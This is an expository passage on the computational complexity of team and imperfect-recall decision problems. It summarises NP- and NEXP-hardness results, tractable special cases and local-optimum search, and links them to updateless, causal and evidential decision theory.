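Suppose two team members each receive the name of a country on a map and answer with one of three colours. They must give the same colour if they have the same country and different colours if they have neighbouring ones. To be sure of success, they must agree in advance on a colouring of the whole map in which no neighbours match, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. With two colours this decision is easy, because the colour of one country determines the colours of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, and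 so on.

*On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis) shows the same boundary for two agents in general. If each agent has two possible decisions, a computer can determine in polynomial time whether they can always make compatible decisions without communicating. If either has three or more, the problem is NP-complete.

The boundary disappears if the team only wants to do as well as possible on average. *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1985) considers two agents who know the joint probabilities of their observations and want to minimise an expected cost. Finding their best policy is NP-hard even if each agent has only two actions and every cost is 0 or 1. If they could share their observations, they would only need to pick the best pair of actions for each pair of observations.

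### Acting over many steps

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) studies teams that act for a fixed number of steps, smaller than the number of possible states of the environment. At each step, every agent makes its own observation and chooses an action. The actions together determine the shared reward and the probabilities of what happens next.

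Under these assumptions, the problem is in P for a single agent that always sees the state and PSPACE-complete for one that sees it only partly. For two or more agents with separate observations, it is NEXP-complete, even if their combined observations reveal the state, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief. A single agent can summarise everything it has seen as probabilities for the current state, but two agents that have seen different things have no shared summary.

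The proof uses a larger version of the map problem. Two agents each receive a location on a board, one binary digit at a time, and name a tile for it. The tiles have to fit together according to fixed rules. With 20 digits for each coordinate, the board has about a trillion squares, but the description of the problem stays short. The joint policy has to specify a tile for every square, so even writing it down takes exponential time.

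Bernstein and colleagues note that if there is no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. This is true even for a single agent that only partly observes the state.

Sharing every observation would reduce the team's problem to a single agent's. But *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) studies special cases in which adding communication doesn't change the worst-case difficulty. These claims are compatible if communication in those cases is penalized or incomplete. Communication also can't help across different worlds, because the mother who sees heads can't consult the mother who sees tails.

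### What these results cover

These results all assume that agents maximise ordinary expected utility. A setting with more general utilities is at least as hard if it includes the same problems with forgetting, teams or long sequences of actions. If every world's outcome depends on a single choice, the results don't apply, and we need a separate argument like the one about the mother.

In one common case, non-separable utility adds little to the worst-case difficulty. In this case, the problem lists all its worlds, and a computer can quickly calculate a given policy's outcome in each world and the utility U of all the outcomes together. It can then check in polynomial time whether a proposed deterministic policy achieves a target utility. Deciding whether such a policy exists is therefore in NP, whether the difficulty comes from joint consequences, the utility function, or both.

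Wei Dai's original setting doesn't meet these conditions, because his worlds are arbitrary programs, which may run forever. The results also leave out the computation needed for the "mathematical intuition" that estimates what those programs do.

### Easier special cases

A problem can be manageable if each choice interacts with only a few others. Suppose 20 observations form a row, with two possible actions at each, and each world's outcome depends on two neighbouring choices. The agent can work along the row, recording the best total so far for each action at the current observation. It needs four values for each of the 19 neighbouring pairs, so it makes 76 evaluations instead of comparing 1,048,576 policies. The same method works when the dependence comes from the utility function, for example if the agent wants each world in a row to match the next.

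Tsitsiklis and Athans prove a similar result for two agents that measure the same quantity with limited error. If their readings never differ by more than a fixed amount, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether the agents can always coordinate.

Limiting the number of connections between the agents' readings does not by itself make the problem easy. The problem stays NP-complete when each of the first agent's readings is compatible with at most three of the second's, and each of the second's with at most two. In this case, the first agent has three actions and the second has two. The problem becomes easy if the limit is two on both sides, because the connections can then form only chains and loops.

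Independence can also make the best policy easier to find. In another of their problems, two sensors each send a yes-or-no message to a centre that has to choose between two hypotheses. Minimising the chance of error is NP-complete in general. But if the readings are independent once we know which hypothesis is true, each sensor only needs a cut-off for how strongly its reading favours one hypothesis. With 20 possible readings per sensor, there are 21 cut-off rules for each, so there are 441 pairs of rules to check instead of about 1.1 trillion.

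An agent with few observations can compare all its deterministic policies. If it may need to randomise, like the absent-minded driver, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) give a method that takes polynomial time, however large the tree, when the total number of actions across all observations is fixed. However, with two observations and two actions for each, their general bound already involves the 16th power of the tree's size. Fixing only the number of observations isn't enough, because the problem is NP-hard even with one observation if the number of actions is unlimited.

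Programmers sometimes make an agent forget so that it has fewer situations to plan for. Poker programs do this by ignoring unimportant details of earlier betting, which leaves more computing power for distinguishing current situations. According to Tewolde and colleagues, this was a key part of the first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em. Without perfect recall, finding the best policy is harder in the worst case, but the simplified game is much smaller.

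### Settling for a local optimum

An agent can also settle for a *local optimum*, a policy that it can't improve by changing its answer to any single observation. To find one, it starts with some policy and changes one answer at a time as long as this helps. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and it ignores gains smaller than 0.01, it can make at most 100 changes.

Tewolde and colleagues use this idea to show that a computer can find an approximate local optimum in polynomial time if the number of actions per observation is fixed. If the permitted error is extremely small, the search is CLS-complete for typical problems in which the agent never passes through the same observation twice. Experts also believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve CLS-complete problems.

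A local optimum can be far worse than the best policy. In the button problem, pressing red twice for $5 is a local optimum even if pressing green twice pays $1 million. Unlike UDT1, UDT1.1 can't get stuck at a local optimum, but it has to solve the harder problem of finding the best policy overall.

Starting again from a different policy may help, but not reliably. Suppose an agent has 20 observations and presses red or green on each. It gets $1 for every red press, except that pressing green every time pays $1,000. From almost any starting policy, each improvement adds another red press, and the agent ends with $20. It can reach the $1,000 only if it starts with at least 19 green presses, which is true of 21 of the 1,048,576 policies.

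Tsitsiklis and Athans attribute the difficulty of team problems to the lack of a simple test for whether a local optimum is the best policy. An exception is a class of problems with quadratic costs and a linear structure, where every local optimum is also the best overall. The same is true whenever expected utility is a concave function of the policy, meaning that its graph never curves upwards. But *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) shows that checking for concavity is hard in games with imperfect recall.

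If an agent can't tell two of its turns apart, the search also depends on what counts as a single change. Suppose it chooses left, right or centre on each turn, and gets $5 only for left followed by right. If it always chooses centre, changing one turn gains nothing, but changing both to a coin toss between left and right, with a separate toss each turn, gets it $1.25 on average.

Causal decision theory considers the first kind of change and evidential decision theory the second. Tewolde and colleagues find that policies that are stable by the causal standard are generally easier to compute, and they ask whether causal reasoning therefore suits agents with limited computing power. The example gives a reason to doubt that it does, because the causal search can stop at a policy worth nothing.
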